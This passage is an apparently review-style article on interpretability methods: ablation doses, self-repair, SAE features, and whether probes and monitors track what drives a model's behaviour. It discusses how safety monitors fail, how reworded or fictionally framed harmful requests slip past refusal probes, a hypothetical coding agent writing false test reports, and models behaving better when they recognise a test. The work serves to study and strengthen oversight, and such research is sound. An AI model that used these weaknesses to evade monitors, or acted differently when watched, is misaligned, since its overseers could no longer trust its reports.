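In both rows the later part's contribution rises by u, and the final output stays the same. The erasing part was already active and only stopped subtracting, while the self-repairing part was off until the ablation. A partial ablation can distinguish the two, though a full one can't. If x falls only to u/2, the erasing part's contribution rises by u/2, while the self-repairing part's rises by the full u.

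In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late MLPs that erase some of an earlier head's output, and erase less when the experimenter removes that head. They attributed another part of the compensation to normalisation, a step in which the model divides an activation by its overall size. If the removed part has size 3 and everything else has size 4, at right angles to it, together they have size 5. With the part removed, the model divides by 4 instead of 5, so everything that remains is 1.25 times as large after normalisation as it was in the intact model, even if no later part changes its output.

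Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use partial ablations to argue that it does have one.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

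In each model, the researchers found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, with a large effect on the answer. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement lowered the margin by 53 to 57%. Swapping every activation would give the model's answer to the partner statement and so reverse the margin, a fall of 200%. Measured against that fall, the core accounts for 26 to 28% of the total effect, which is a lot for one or two neurons. The researchers give the core's share as 53 to 57%, which overstates it.

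The dose λ measures how much of the core's original signal is left. If *m* is the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus its own, then replacing its activation with the value *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Setting λ = 1 leaves the neuron intact, λ = 0 moves it to the midpoint, where its value is the same for both statements, and λ = −1 gives it the partner's value.

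A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false statement paired with it, and its average over a balanced dataset is 4.

| Ablation | New value | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal here. Zero ablation pushes the neuron's activation well into the range that indicates "false", which inverts the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Resample ablation either changes nothing or swaps the signal completely. The size of the change depends on the data, so a researcher using these methods doesn't choose it.

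Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If another pair has activations of 6 and 5, replacing the 6 with 4 gives a dose of −3, because the small gap between the two activations magnifies the dose. In the real models, mean ablation produced doses as extreme as 5.1.

### Opposition that an ablation releases

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's dose and measured how much certain later units contributed to the margin. Using only the model's weights, they had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were output channels or directions in attention heads and MLPs. To measure a unit's contribution E, they ran the partner statement with its core moved toward or past the midpoint by the same amount, gave the unit its activation from that run, and recorded how far the margin fell.

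Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

At λ = 0 the core doesn't distinguish the two statements, so the unit's contribution there, *own*, must come from information that reached it by other routes. The slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. As the core's signal is lost, the contribution rises if γ is negative, making the unit a counterweight, and falls if γ is positive, making it a relay.

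Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 may also be connected to the core, since six of them narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The researchers tested only units with readable truth-related words, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

One Mistral neuron has *own* = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is at the midpoint, and by almost nothing when the core is swapped. Removing the core's signal therefore recovers 0.40 of the margin through this neuron. The neuron still works against the right answer after the removal, but half as strongly, so it doesn't take over the core's job. The strongest counterweight in each of the four models has a negative *own* value, so it also still works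 against the right answer when the core's signal is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation comes mostly from opposition already present in the intact model, which an ablation releases. The model doesn't need to detect the damage or switch anything on.

Another Mistral neuron looks much more like a backup. It has *own* = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its fitted contribution is close to zero in the intact model and 0.095 at the midpoint. A single ablation would make the neuron appear to have just switched on. According to the fitted line, it had evidence from other routes all along, but the core's influence cancelled it. Both neurons count as counterweights, but only this one is a redundant signal in the full sense, because it supplies evidence for the right answer once the core's signal is gone.

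The straight line is a good approximation. The researchers fitted it to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. Its typical error was about 9% of a unit's range, and it explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses even better. Both results are evidence against a sharp switch in these units, which would have produced a flat stretch followed by a jump. Beyond a full swap, most responses level off and the line no longer holds.

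Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output direction also tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that the slope reflects the weights the model learned in training and isn't just a product of the experiment. The alignment doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

The researchers also swapped the activations of two name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that Wang's group had labelled as backups. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head that earlier work had found to suppress the name the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13.

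Three of the four large models have two core neurons, so they can be tested for an OR arrangement, in which either neuron can stand in for the other. In that case, dosing both should change the later units by more than the sum of the two separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues report this larger-than-additive effect at low doses and attribute it to the signal that the untouched core still carries, but their detailed results show it only in Mistral. In Gemma, fully swapping both neurons changed the later units by 0.43 on average, less than the 0.47 total from swapping them separately (0.34 and 0.13).

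Parts of the older view still hold. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, but their swap replaces one signal with another and needn't shrink the activation. They accept that normalisation still matters when an experimenter deletes a part. They also don't rule out units that activate only after an ablation. Such units could easily be missing from a set of units chosen for their truth-related words.

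The later attention layer in Chinchilla 7B might be one of these, or it might be a counterweight. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation grew roughly in proportion to a layer's direct effect, which fits a standing connection. But they compared full ablations across different prompts, not partial ablations on the same prompt. The new evidence comes from two narrow tasks, each with a one-word answer.

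### One head or three in an X-ray classifier

When an ablation has little effect, researchers often attribute this to redundancy. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) uses redundancy to explain why ablating an attention head that focuses on text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays has little effect. A classifier that relies on such text could fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

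The head divides its attention among 196 patches of the image. In the first X-ray that Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, it put 35% on one corner patch containing text. It focused on the corner in 123 of 200 images. When they replaced the corner text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77. This is good evidence that the text draws the head's attention.

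They then zeroed the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays, and later zeroed two more heads along with it.

| Heads removed | Predictions changed, all images | Corner-focused images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

(The shares in the bottom row imply 21 changed predictions out of 200, or 10.5%, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

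Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the classifier encodes the text redundantly, in more heads than the three they removed. If so, the diagnosis would stay the same in the corner-focused images because other heads still supply the text. But the classifier may not use the text for its diagnosis. Removing the heads would then affect the diagnosis equally in both groups of images. The diagnosis changed at least as often in the other images, so the results fit this explanation just as well.

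The increase in damage from 5% with one head removed to 10% with three removed doesn't show whether the heads are redundant. In an OR arrangement, removing one head should do almost nothing and removing all the copies should do a lot, mainly in images with text. Heads that each contribute separately could also produce the doubling. To show redundancy, the researchers would also need to remove each of the other two heads alone.

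It is also doubtful that the other two heads carry information about the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi picked them because their attention was unusually focused overall, but neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any single patch, similar to many unfocused heads. They identified all three heads in a general image model but removed them from a classifier that someone else had trained further. The groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the bottom row runs from about 11 percentage points fewer changes in the corner-focused images to about 7 points more.

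A better test would use the edited images. If removing the text from the picture often changes the diagnosis but removing the heads doesn't, the text must affect the diagnosis through other parts of the model. If removing the text doesn't change the diagnosis either, the text has no effect on it, and the test gives no evidence of redundancy.

### Zero and mean ablation in practice

Whether a removed part seems to matter can depend on the value that replaces it. An independent researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the source of one feature. This feature becomes active when a text repeats an earlier word, and it helps the model continue the repeated pattern. The researcher built 2,000 test sequences in which token A came before token B and then appeared again, so that the model should predict B. The table shows how much the feature's strength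 changed when the researcher removed single attention heads.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 clearly looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but the link between them disappears under mean ablation. The researcher trusts the mean ablation result more because zeroing a head gives later layers unusual input.

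That is a reasonable concern, but mean ablation can also leave in place the signal it should remove. By the dose formula, its average dose on cases that contain the signal is 2q − 1, where *q* is the share of examples in the average that contain it. The dose is 0 if half the examples contain the signal, which removes it, and 1 if they all do, which removes nothing. All of the test sequences repeated a token, so the result depends on how much the average drew on positions before the repeat. Averaging over equal numbers of sequences with and without a repeated token would give a clearer answer.

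The researcher also removed whole groups of features from the running model, starting with those most closely tied to repetition. Before the removals, the model predicted B with about 58% accuracy.

| Features removed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Extra fall per added feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, so the effect of removing the top 50 is real. But the top five account for only about a quarter of that effect, and the model still gets about 48% right without all 50, so the signal is clearly spread out. Removing the first features lowers accuracy the most, and each further removal lowers it less. This pattern doesn't suggest an OR arrangement among these features, in which accuracy would fall little at first and then drop suddenly once the last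 copy was gone.

The size of the effect depended on the SAE's random seed. Removing the top 50 features caused drops of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points with three different seeds, so a study using only the second seed would have reported nearly twice the effect of one using only the first. Each SAE had a feature for repeated tokens among its top five, though the feature's index differed between SAEs.

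Other behaviours are much less spread out. In some models, researchers have found that refusing harmful requests depends on a single direction.

### A monitor before or after the removed part

Compensation happens only in layers after the removed part, so a monitor that reads an earlier layer gets the same activations as before if the text is the same. Ahmad and colleagues confirmed this in Qwen and Mistral, where the activations of 16 units that no core neuron could reach did not change at all. But if the removal changes the text the model writes, activations in the early layers change too, because that text becomes input for later tokens.

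Removing a late part therefore doesn't change what an early monitor reads at the same token, so the monitor can't detect the consequences within that token. If an engineer removes a late part and the coding agent stops making false reports, the early monitor may still raise alarms for a while, because it reads the same activations that used to precede false reports.

A monitor placed after the removed part reads an activation that lacks that part's contribution and may also contain compensation. Suppose the core adds 4 to the projection that the monitor reads, other parts add 2, and a later counterweight subtracts three quarters of whatever the core adds. Suppose also that honest reports have a projection of 0 throughout, and that each monitor's threshold is half its normal reading on a false report.

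| What the monitor reads | Intact | Core removed | Threshold | Alarm after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer before the core | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Between the core and the counterweight | 6 | 2 | 3 | No |
| After the counterweight | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| The counterweight's own strength | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | No |

The monitor just before the counterweight and the one after it both have a signal of 2 left, but only the later one still works. It works only because the counterweight had already reduced its normal reading, and its threshold with it. If noise or false alarms forced the engineer to set that threshold at 2.5, the later monitor would fail too. A monitor that reads the counterweight itself has no signal left.

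A monitor may still fail after the model's behaviour recovers. McGrath and colleagues measured how far later layers restored one token's logit, but they leave open whether those layers also replace the features that the removed layer would have supplied. The coding agent could still write "All tests passed" because later neurons suppress those words less, even though there is still no signal along the direction the monitor reads. Detecting this failure requires testing the monitor on activations recorded after the removal, with all later layers running.

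## Whether the features a monitor reads are the ones that drive behaviour

A monitor can stop tracking a model's behaviour even when every feature it reads is intact. Suppose the invented coding agent often apologises when a task goes badly, which is also when it writes most of its false reports. In the developer's test set, it apologises in 90% of false reports and 5% of honest ones. Ten features respond to apologies, so a monitor that reads them catches 90% of the false reports.

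This signal passes the usual tests of redundancy. The monitor still works after an engineer deletes five of the ten features, and a new probe trained on the remaining five works too. But removing all ten from the running agent stops the apologies without reducing the number of false reports. Difficult tasks cause both, so the apology features carry information about the false reports without helping to produce them.

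If the developer then instructs the agent to stop apologising, the monitor will miss nearly every false report. The redundancy tests did not reveal this risk, because they check whether the features can replace one another, not whether apologies will keep accompanying false reports. Monitors can also easily end up reading features for topic and writing style that don't drive the behaviour, since these often differ between the positive and negative examples in a training set.

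Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that a feature is a bystander, since a backup or compensation can hide its role.

### When prediction is enough

If live traffic resembles the test set and the developer wants only alerts, the apology monitor can rely on features that predict the behaviour, whether or not they cause it. Some causes are even useless as predictors. For example, the agent can't write a false report without the parts of the model that produce English sentences, but those parts are just as active when it writes an honest one.

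The reply holds only if the link between the bystander and the behaviour stays the same. Retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or giving it a new kind of task could change its style without changing the behaviour. The reply also fails if the developer wants to prevent false reports by suppressing the features that predict them.

A causal feature is safer to monitor than a merely correlated one only if the behaviour can't happen without it. If either of two attention heads can produce a false report, a monitor that reads only one head will miss the false reports that come from the other, even though both heads are causes. So a developer has to keep measuring the monitor's recall on newly labelled cases even if it reads causal features, and much more often if those features may only be correlated with the behaviour.

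### What recorded activations leave open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses an example to show how a probe can mispredict the effect of an intervention. An activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, which are equal in all recorded data, and the model's output is h₂. A probe that reads h₁ with a weight of 1 predicts the output perfectly. That weight implies that raising h₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1, but changing h₁ alone has no effect on the output.

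More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. For any number *k*, a model with the output

F(h) = h₂ + k(h₁ − h₂)

behaves identically on every recorded activation, because h₁ − h₂ is always zero there. But raising h₁ by 1 now changes the output by *k*, which could be large, small or negative. Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which the recorded ones never vary, then correlations, probe weights and every other statistic of the recorded data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about the model that would rule out such extra terms.

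A developer with access to the model's weights does know more. The gradient ∇F(h) gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each entry of the activation. Multiplying it by the planned edit Δ(h) and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the edit's effect:

α = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h).

The difference between the change that a probe implies, ρ, and this estimate has three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e.

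The term *s* arises when the output curves, so that the slope across prompts differs from the local slope. The term *c* arises because other entries usually move together with the one the probe reads, while the edit moves only some of them. In the example with two equal entries, *c* accounts for the whole gap. The term *e* arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. This can happen in an ablation, which removes more on prompts where the feature is stronger.

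Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They ablated single SAE features in four models and checked whether each method correctly predicted if the right answer's log-probability would rise or fall.

| Model | Gradient prediction correct | Probe prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
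| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. It read only the prompt's last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was active only at earlier tokens. The low figures don't mean that the probe usually gets the direction backwards.

Probes also poorly predicted the model's response at the last token, even though they could read the feature there. When the researchers pushed the activation slightly along directions with large probe weights, the median response in each model was less than 1% of what the probe implied. The gradient's prediction was almost exact for these small pushes, but it was inaccurate for most features at five times the feature's highest observed activation. Gradients can help choose which features to ablate using little compute, but they can't replace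 the ablation.

One prompt illustrates how misleading a ranking can be. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that a statistical importance test had ranked first barely changed this, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. (Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their main results, so it isn't independent evidence.)

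### A truth probe taken apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a similar comparison to a probe closer to safety work. The researchers instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and had it respond to factual statements with "True" or "False". At layer 20, a linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers tested whether the SAE features behind that probe also determined the model's answer.

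They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used each feature's alignment with the probe's direction, |w·dᵢ|. The gradient ranking used how sensitive the model's margin (the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False") was to each feature's strength. The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance.

The researchers then subtracted groups of 16 features from the activation and let the model continue. They counted how many answers flipped and measured how far the probe's score moved relative to its original value.

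| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. That is the paper's main evidence that a probe's weights don't identify what the model uses.

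The top row of the table limits this conclusion. The paper's learned mask, which also takes activations into account, selected the 16 features in that row, and removing them flipped the most answers and moved the probe the most. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than removing these features did. As the paper acknowledges, the problem is ranking features by their directions alone, because a well-aligned feature may rarely be active.

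Removing more features sometimes had a smaller effect. The researchers cumulatively removed the features high in both rankings, starting with the most important. The share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The average margin fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then recovered to 1.87. According to the paper, the lowest-ranked features push the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancels part of the earlier effect. An engineer who tested only the full set might have concluded that these features have little influence on the answer, although removing just the top 16 flips more answers than removing all 126.

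Even the features that affect the model's answers may not cause it to deceive. In one run on 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Removal made the model less likely to say "True", whether or not that was a lie, so a deception monitor that reads these features would not necessarily be detecting a cause of dishonesty.

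The researchers also tried the method on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The method failed because the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the mask's top 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it ran on the original activations. Most of the signal was in the part of the activation that the SAE misses. A signal can therefore survive feature ablations because the SAE doesn't capture it, so its survival doesn't show whether the model uses it.

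### Tracing a probe's score and the next word

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a probe's score back through the model instead of ranking features at one layer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds each MLP's output from sparse features at the same and earlier layers. For every prompt, they listed the features that contributed most to the probe's score and those that contributed most to the next token. They then removed the features found only on the probe list, only on the output list, or on both.

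The table gives the probe's score in Gemma 2 2B after each removal and, in brackets, how often the predicted next token changed.

| Concept | Intact | Probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
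| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

(The reasoning probe gave these prompts negative scores, so removing its signal moves the score up towards zero.)

Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits a model uses to represent a concept don't causally overlap with those that produce its output. The two middle columns do show a sharp separation, and a smaller Llama model gave a similar pattern. But the shared features make up 46% to 60% of the probe list, depending on the concept. For every concept except sentiment, removing them moved the probe's score more than removing the probe-only features did. About half of what the probe depends on therefore also helps determine the next token.

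The way the researchers formed the groups also makes a separation more likely. The probe-only group leaves out the features that matter most for the next token, so removing it should rarely change that token. The researchers did not compare it with a random group of the same size. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. A model might keep the same next word but become more toxic two sentences later, or change the word without becoming any less toxic.

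The individual features are a bigger concern for monitoring than the overlap. The most informative sentiment feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts, with almost the same strength on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews. A feature tied to the reasoning probe responds to questions that offer two alternatives, such as "formal or casual". One of the main truthfulness features responds to place names, and the training data included many false statements about where cities are. A lie about test results contains no place names, so that feature wouldn't help a monitor catch the coding agent telling one.

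### Detect, steer and silence

An independent researcher proposed in 2026 that a direction should pass three tests before a developer treats it as a handle on a behaviour:

- Detect: the projection on the direction separates positive from negative cases.
- Steer: pushing activations against the direction makes the behaviour less frequent, and a stronger push has a larger effect.
- Silence: removing the direction while the model runs makes the behaviour less frequent.

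A direction can pass the steering test even if the model doesn't normally use it. If it overlaps even slightly with a direction that drives the behaviour, a large enough push along it will change that behaviour. Silencing is a stricter test because it removes only the activation already present along the direction.

The researcher tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each direction was computed either as the difference between the class averages or by logistic regression. All of them passed the steering test, according to the researcher, but the silencing results were mixed.

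| Model and behaviour | Difference of averages silences? | Logistic regression silences? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, the rate rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No (AUROC 0.49) | Not at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The researcher also reports that every direction passed the detection test, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on new data, but the 0.49 for Mistral contradicts this. If the 0.49 is right, the probe couldn't detect refusal at all, so its failure to suppress refusal is no evidence that a good detector can read a feature that doesn't drive the behaviour. The Gemma result and the Llama sycophancy result are better examples.

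The proposed explanation is confounding. If the prompts a model refuses are also more formal than the ones it answers, for example, the difference between the class averages mixes the direction that causes refusal with one that tracks formality, and formality may dominate. To correct for this, the researcher finds the direction along which examples of the same class vary most, removes it, and recalculates the difference. In Gemma 2, silencing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas silencing the original direction had raised them by 3.

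This explanation seems to conflict with the theorem behind LEACE. According to that theorem, removing the difference between the class averages prevents every linear probe from detecting the signal, so we might expect the model to lose the signal too.

In a small example of how refusal can survive, each activation has two entries. The first drives refusal, and the model refuses whenever this entry exceeds 1. The second tracks formality. Harmful prompts average (2, 1) and harmless ones average (0, −5), so the difference between the averages is (2, 6), which is mostly formality.

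| Edit | Harmful average | Harmless average | Can a linear probe separate them? | Does the model refuse the harmful prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, −5) | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the difference of averages | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | No | Yes |
| Remove the first entry | (0, 1) | (0, −5) | Yes | No |

Removing the difference between the harmful and harmless averages leaves both at 1.5 in the first entry. That is above the model's threshold, so the model refuses both kinds of prompt, even though the probe can no longer tell them apart. Removing only the first entry stops the refusals, but a probe can still use formality to distinguish the prompts.

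The theorem and the silencing results are compatible, but the researcher's explanation needs qualifying because removing the confounded direction doesn't leave the causal one fully intact. The first entry no longer distinguishes the two groups, which an engineer would notice by also measuring refusals on harmless prompts. In a real model, later layers can also use nonlinear differences that a linear probe can't, or read the signal from token positions where the class averages differ along another direction.

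The correction works in this example if formality varies most within each class. Removing formality from the difference (2, 6) leaves (2, 0), the direction that drives refusal. The cosine between the original and corrected directions is 0.32. The researcher suggests using this cosine as a warning sign, keeping the original direction if it is at least 0.80 and switching to the corrected one otherwise. The engineer then removes the chosen direction from the running model and accepts that direction only if the behaviour clearly becomes rarer.

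On 22 test cases, this procedure found all 17 directions that could silence the behaviour and raised a warning on the other five. But the researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work on new models. The work comes from one person and covers only two behaviours. The silencing test is sound and easy to run, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

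### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers have run a related experiment on their own models. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so a probe that detects this recognition helps developers judge how far to trust the results. The probe can't show whether the recognition changes the model's behaviour, but developers can check this by suppressing the internal representation of it and repeating the test.

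Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this experiment, which used staged opportunities to misbehave and longer simulated conversations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered the model along SAE features related to evaluations, and along directions found by contrasting statements such as "this scenario is real" and "this scenario is fiction". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases misbehaved more.

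Later models gave mixed results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the same kind of suppression modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour in that model. *Evaluation Awareness*, summarising the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with the suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. A commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card describes a larger rise in deception than in earlier models.

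The increases suggest that these representations affect behaviour. Steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the evidence is convincing only if equally strong steering along random directions doesn't have the same effect.

A small effect is harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. If steering against evaluation awareness changes behaviour little, the model may recognise the test without acting on it, or the steering may have missed other copies of the same information. Training a new probe on the steered activations would help show which explanation is right.

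## When redundant features fail together

A monitor that works after an engineer deletes any one of its features can still lose all of them at once. Suppose the monitor for the hypothetical coding agent reads twenty features and needs at least six of them to work. Each feature has a 10% chance of failing in any month, so on average two fail. The risk to the monitor depends on whether the features fail for separate reasons.

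If the failures are independent, the chance that 15 or more features fail in the same month is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 15 to 20,

which comes to about 1 in 100 billion. If a single cause removes all twenty, the chance is 1 in 10. In both cases each feature works nine months out of ten, so records of single features can't distinguish them.

Even a rare shared cause can make the monitor fail far more often. Suppose something disables all twenty features in 1% of months, and each feature still fails in 10% of months overall, with its other failures independent. The monitor now fails in about 1% of months, roughly a billion times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Yet the correlation between any two features' failures is only 0.09, and an engineer who watched the monitor for two years would have a 79% chance of never seeing all twenty features fail together.

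Ablation tests don't measure the risk that redundant features fail together, because the engineer picks which features to delete and leaves the rest intact. Estimating that risk requires examining the events that could disable many features in practice.

### A change in the form of the input

Some monitors are probes that read a prompt only at its last token, where attention has already gathered information from the earlier ones. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested whether these probes still work when a harmful request takes an unfamiliar form. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and benign prompts. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, first plain and then with misleading framing, and on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

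| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

All three probes missed more requests once the framing changed, and OLMo's missed more than a third. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of the harmless questions.

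Each probe begins by reducing the activation's 4,096 entries to 64 numbers, so it can respond only to a 64-dimensional subspace. Doda subtracted the average activation for benign training prompts from the average for the missed requests, and calculated what share of the difference's squared length lay in that subspace. It was 3.5% for Llama, 2.4% for Mistral and 3.2% for OLMo.

Those shares are small, but a random direction would have a share of only about 1.6% (64 divided by 4,096). Even the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts, which the probes learned to detect, has a share of just 9.0% to 12.6%. The missed requests' low shares also follow partly from how Doda selected those requests, since a request that the probe misses can't stand out much in the subspace that the probe reads.

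Widening the probes from 64 numbers to 1,024 did not reliably help. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo. This is probably because the wider probes learned from the same plain prompts. They could use more directions, but training did not reward them for using the ones that matter for wrapped requests.

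Doda then looked for the signal at earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 misses across the three models, the wrapped prompt contained the original request word for word. The same probe flagged all 279 when applied to the request's tokens. For Llama, the probe's highest score on those tokens averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the end of the prompt.

A high score on the request's tokens is weak evidence that the probe recognised the request, or that the signal has a spare copy, because the probe scores high somewhere in almost any prompt. When Doda took the highest score over all tokens, the probe flagged every wrapped request and every harmless question. Llama's highest score on the harmless questions also averaged 0.998.

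A method that uses the whole sequence of activations gave better evidence. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from benign prompts, then checked which model fit a new prompt better. This caught 90% to 94% of the wrapped requests that the last-token probes had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless questions. So the earlier tokens probably do hold usable information. But the tests included no harmless requests in the same misleading framing, so the method may partly detect the framing.

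### Suppression by other features

Features can also fail together because other features suppress them. A feature switches on when the activation's projection on its encoder direction passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, a harmful request adds 5 to the projection, and features that respond to a fictional setting subtract 4. The projection is then 1, so the feature stays at zero, as it would for a harmless request such as a cake recipe. A probe that reads feature strengths can't distinguish the two zeros. A probe on the raw activation might distinguish the two requests if it has learned to detect the fictional setting from other parts of the activation and correct for it.

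Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for suppressed features using transcoders that rebuild the output of one MLP at a time. They first searched for features that help a model refuse harmful requests. For each one, they added up the influence of the active features that suppress it, weighting each by its strength. They then compared requests the model refused with reworded versions of the same requests that it complied with.

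Swain and Dutta list ten features for each of three instruction-tuned models. The reworded requests lowered the activation of 20 of these 30 features, and suppression rose for 19 of the 20. Of the ten features that became more active, only two had more suppression. They also ranked the features by a score that combines how strongly the refused requests drive a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often removing it ends a refusal. For the top three features in each model, suppression rose by a factor of 1.7 to 4 and activation fell by 20% to 80%.

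Reading more features would have reduced the loss. Suppose a monitor of Qwen3 8B adds up feature strengths, and each feature contributes equally on the refused requests. If the monitor reads only the top three features, the rewording removes 52% of its signal. If it reads all ten, the average loss is 19%, because four of them become more active.

These figures don't show that the features fail on the same prompt, because Swain and Dutta tested each feature on its own set of requests, the ones where it was most active. Choosing requests this way also exaggerates the fall, since a feature will usually be weaker on any rewording of them. Comparing these requests with reworded versions that the model still refused would show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

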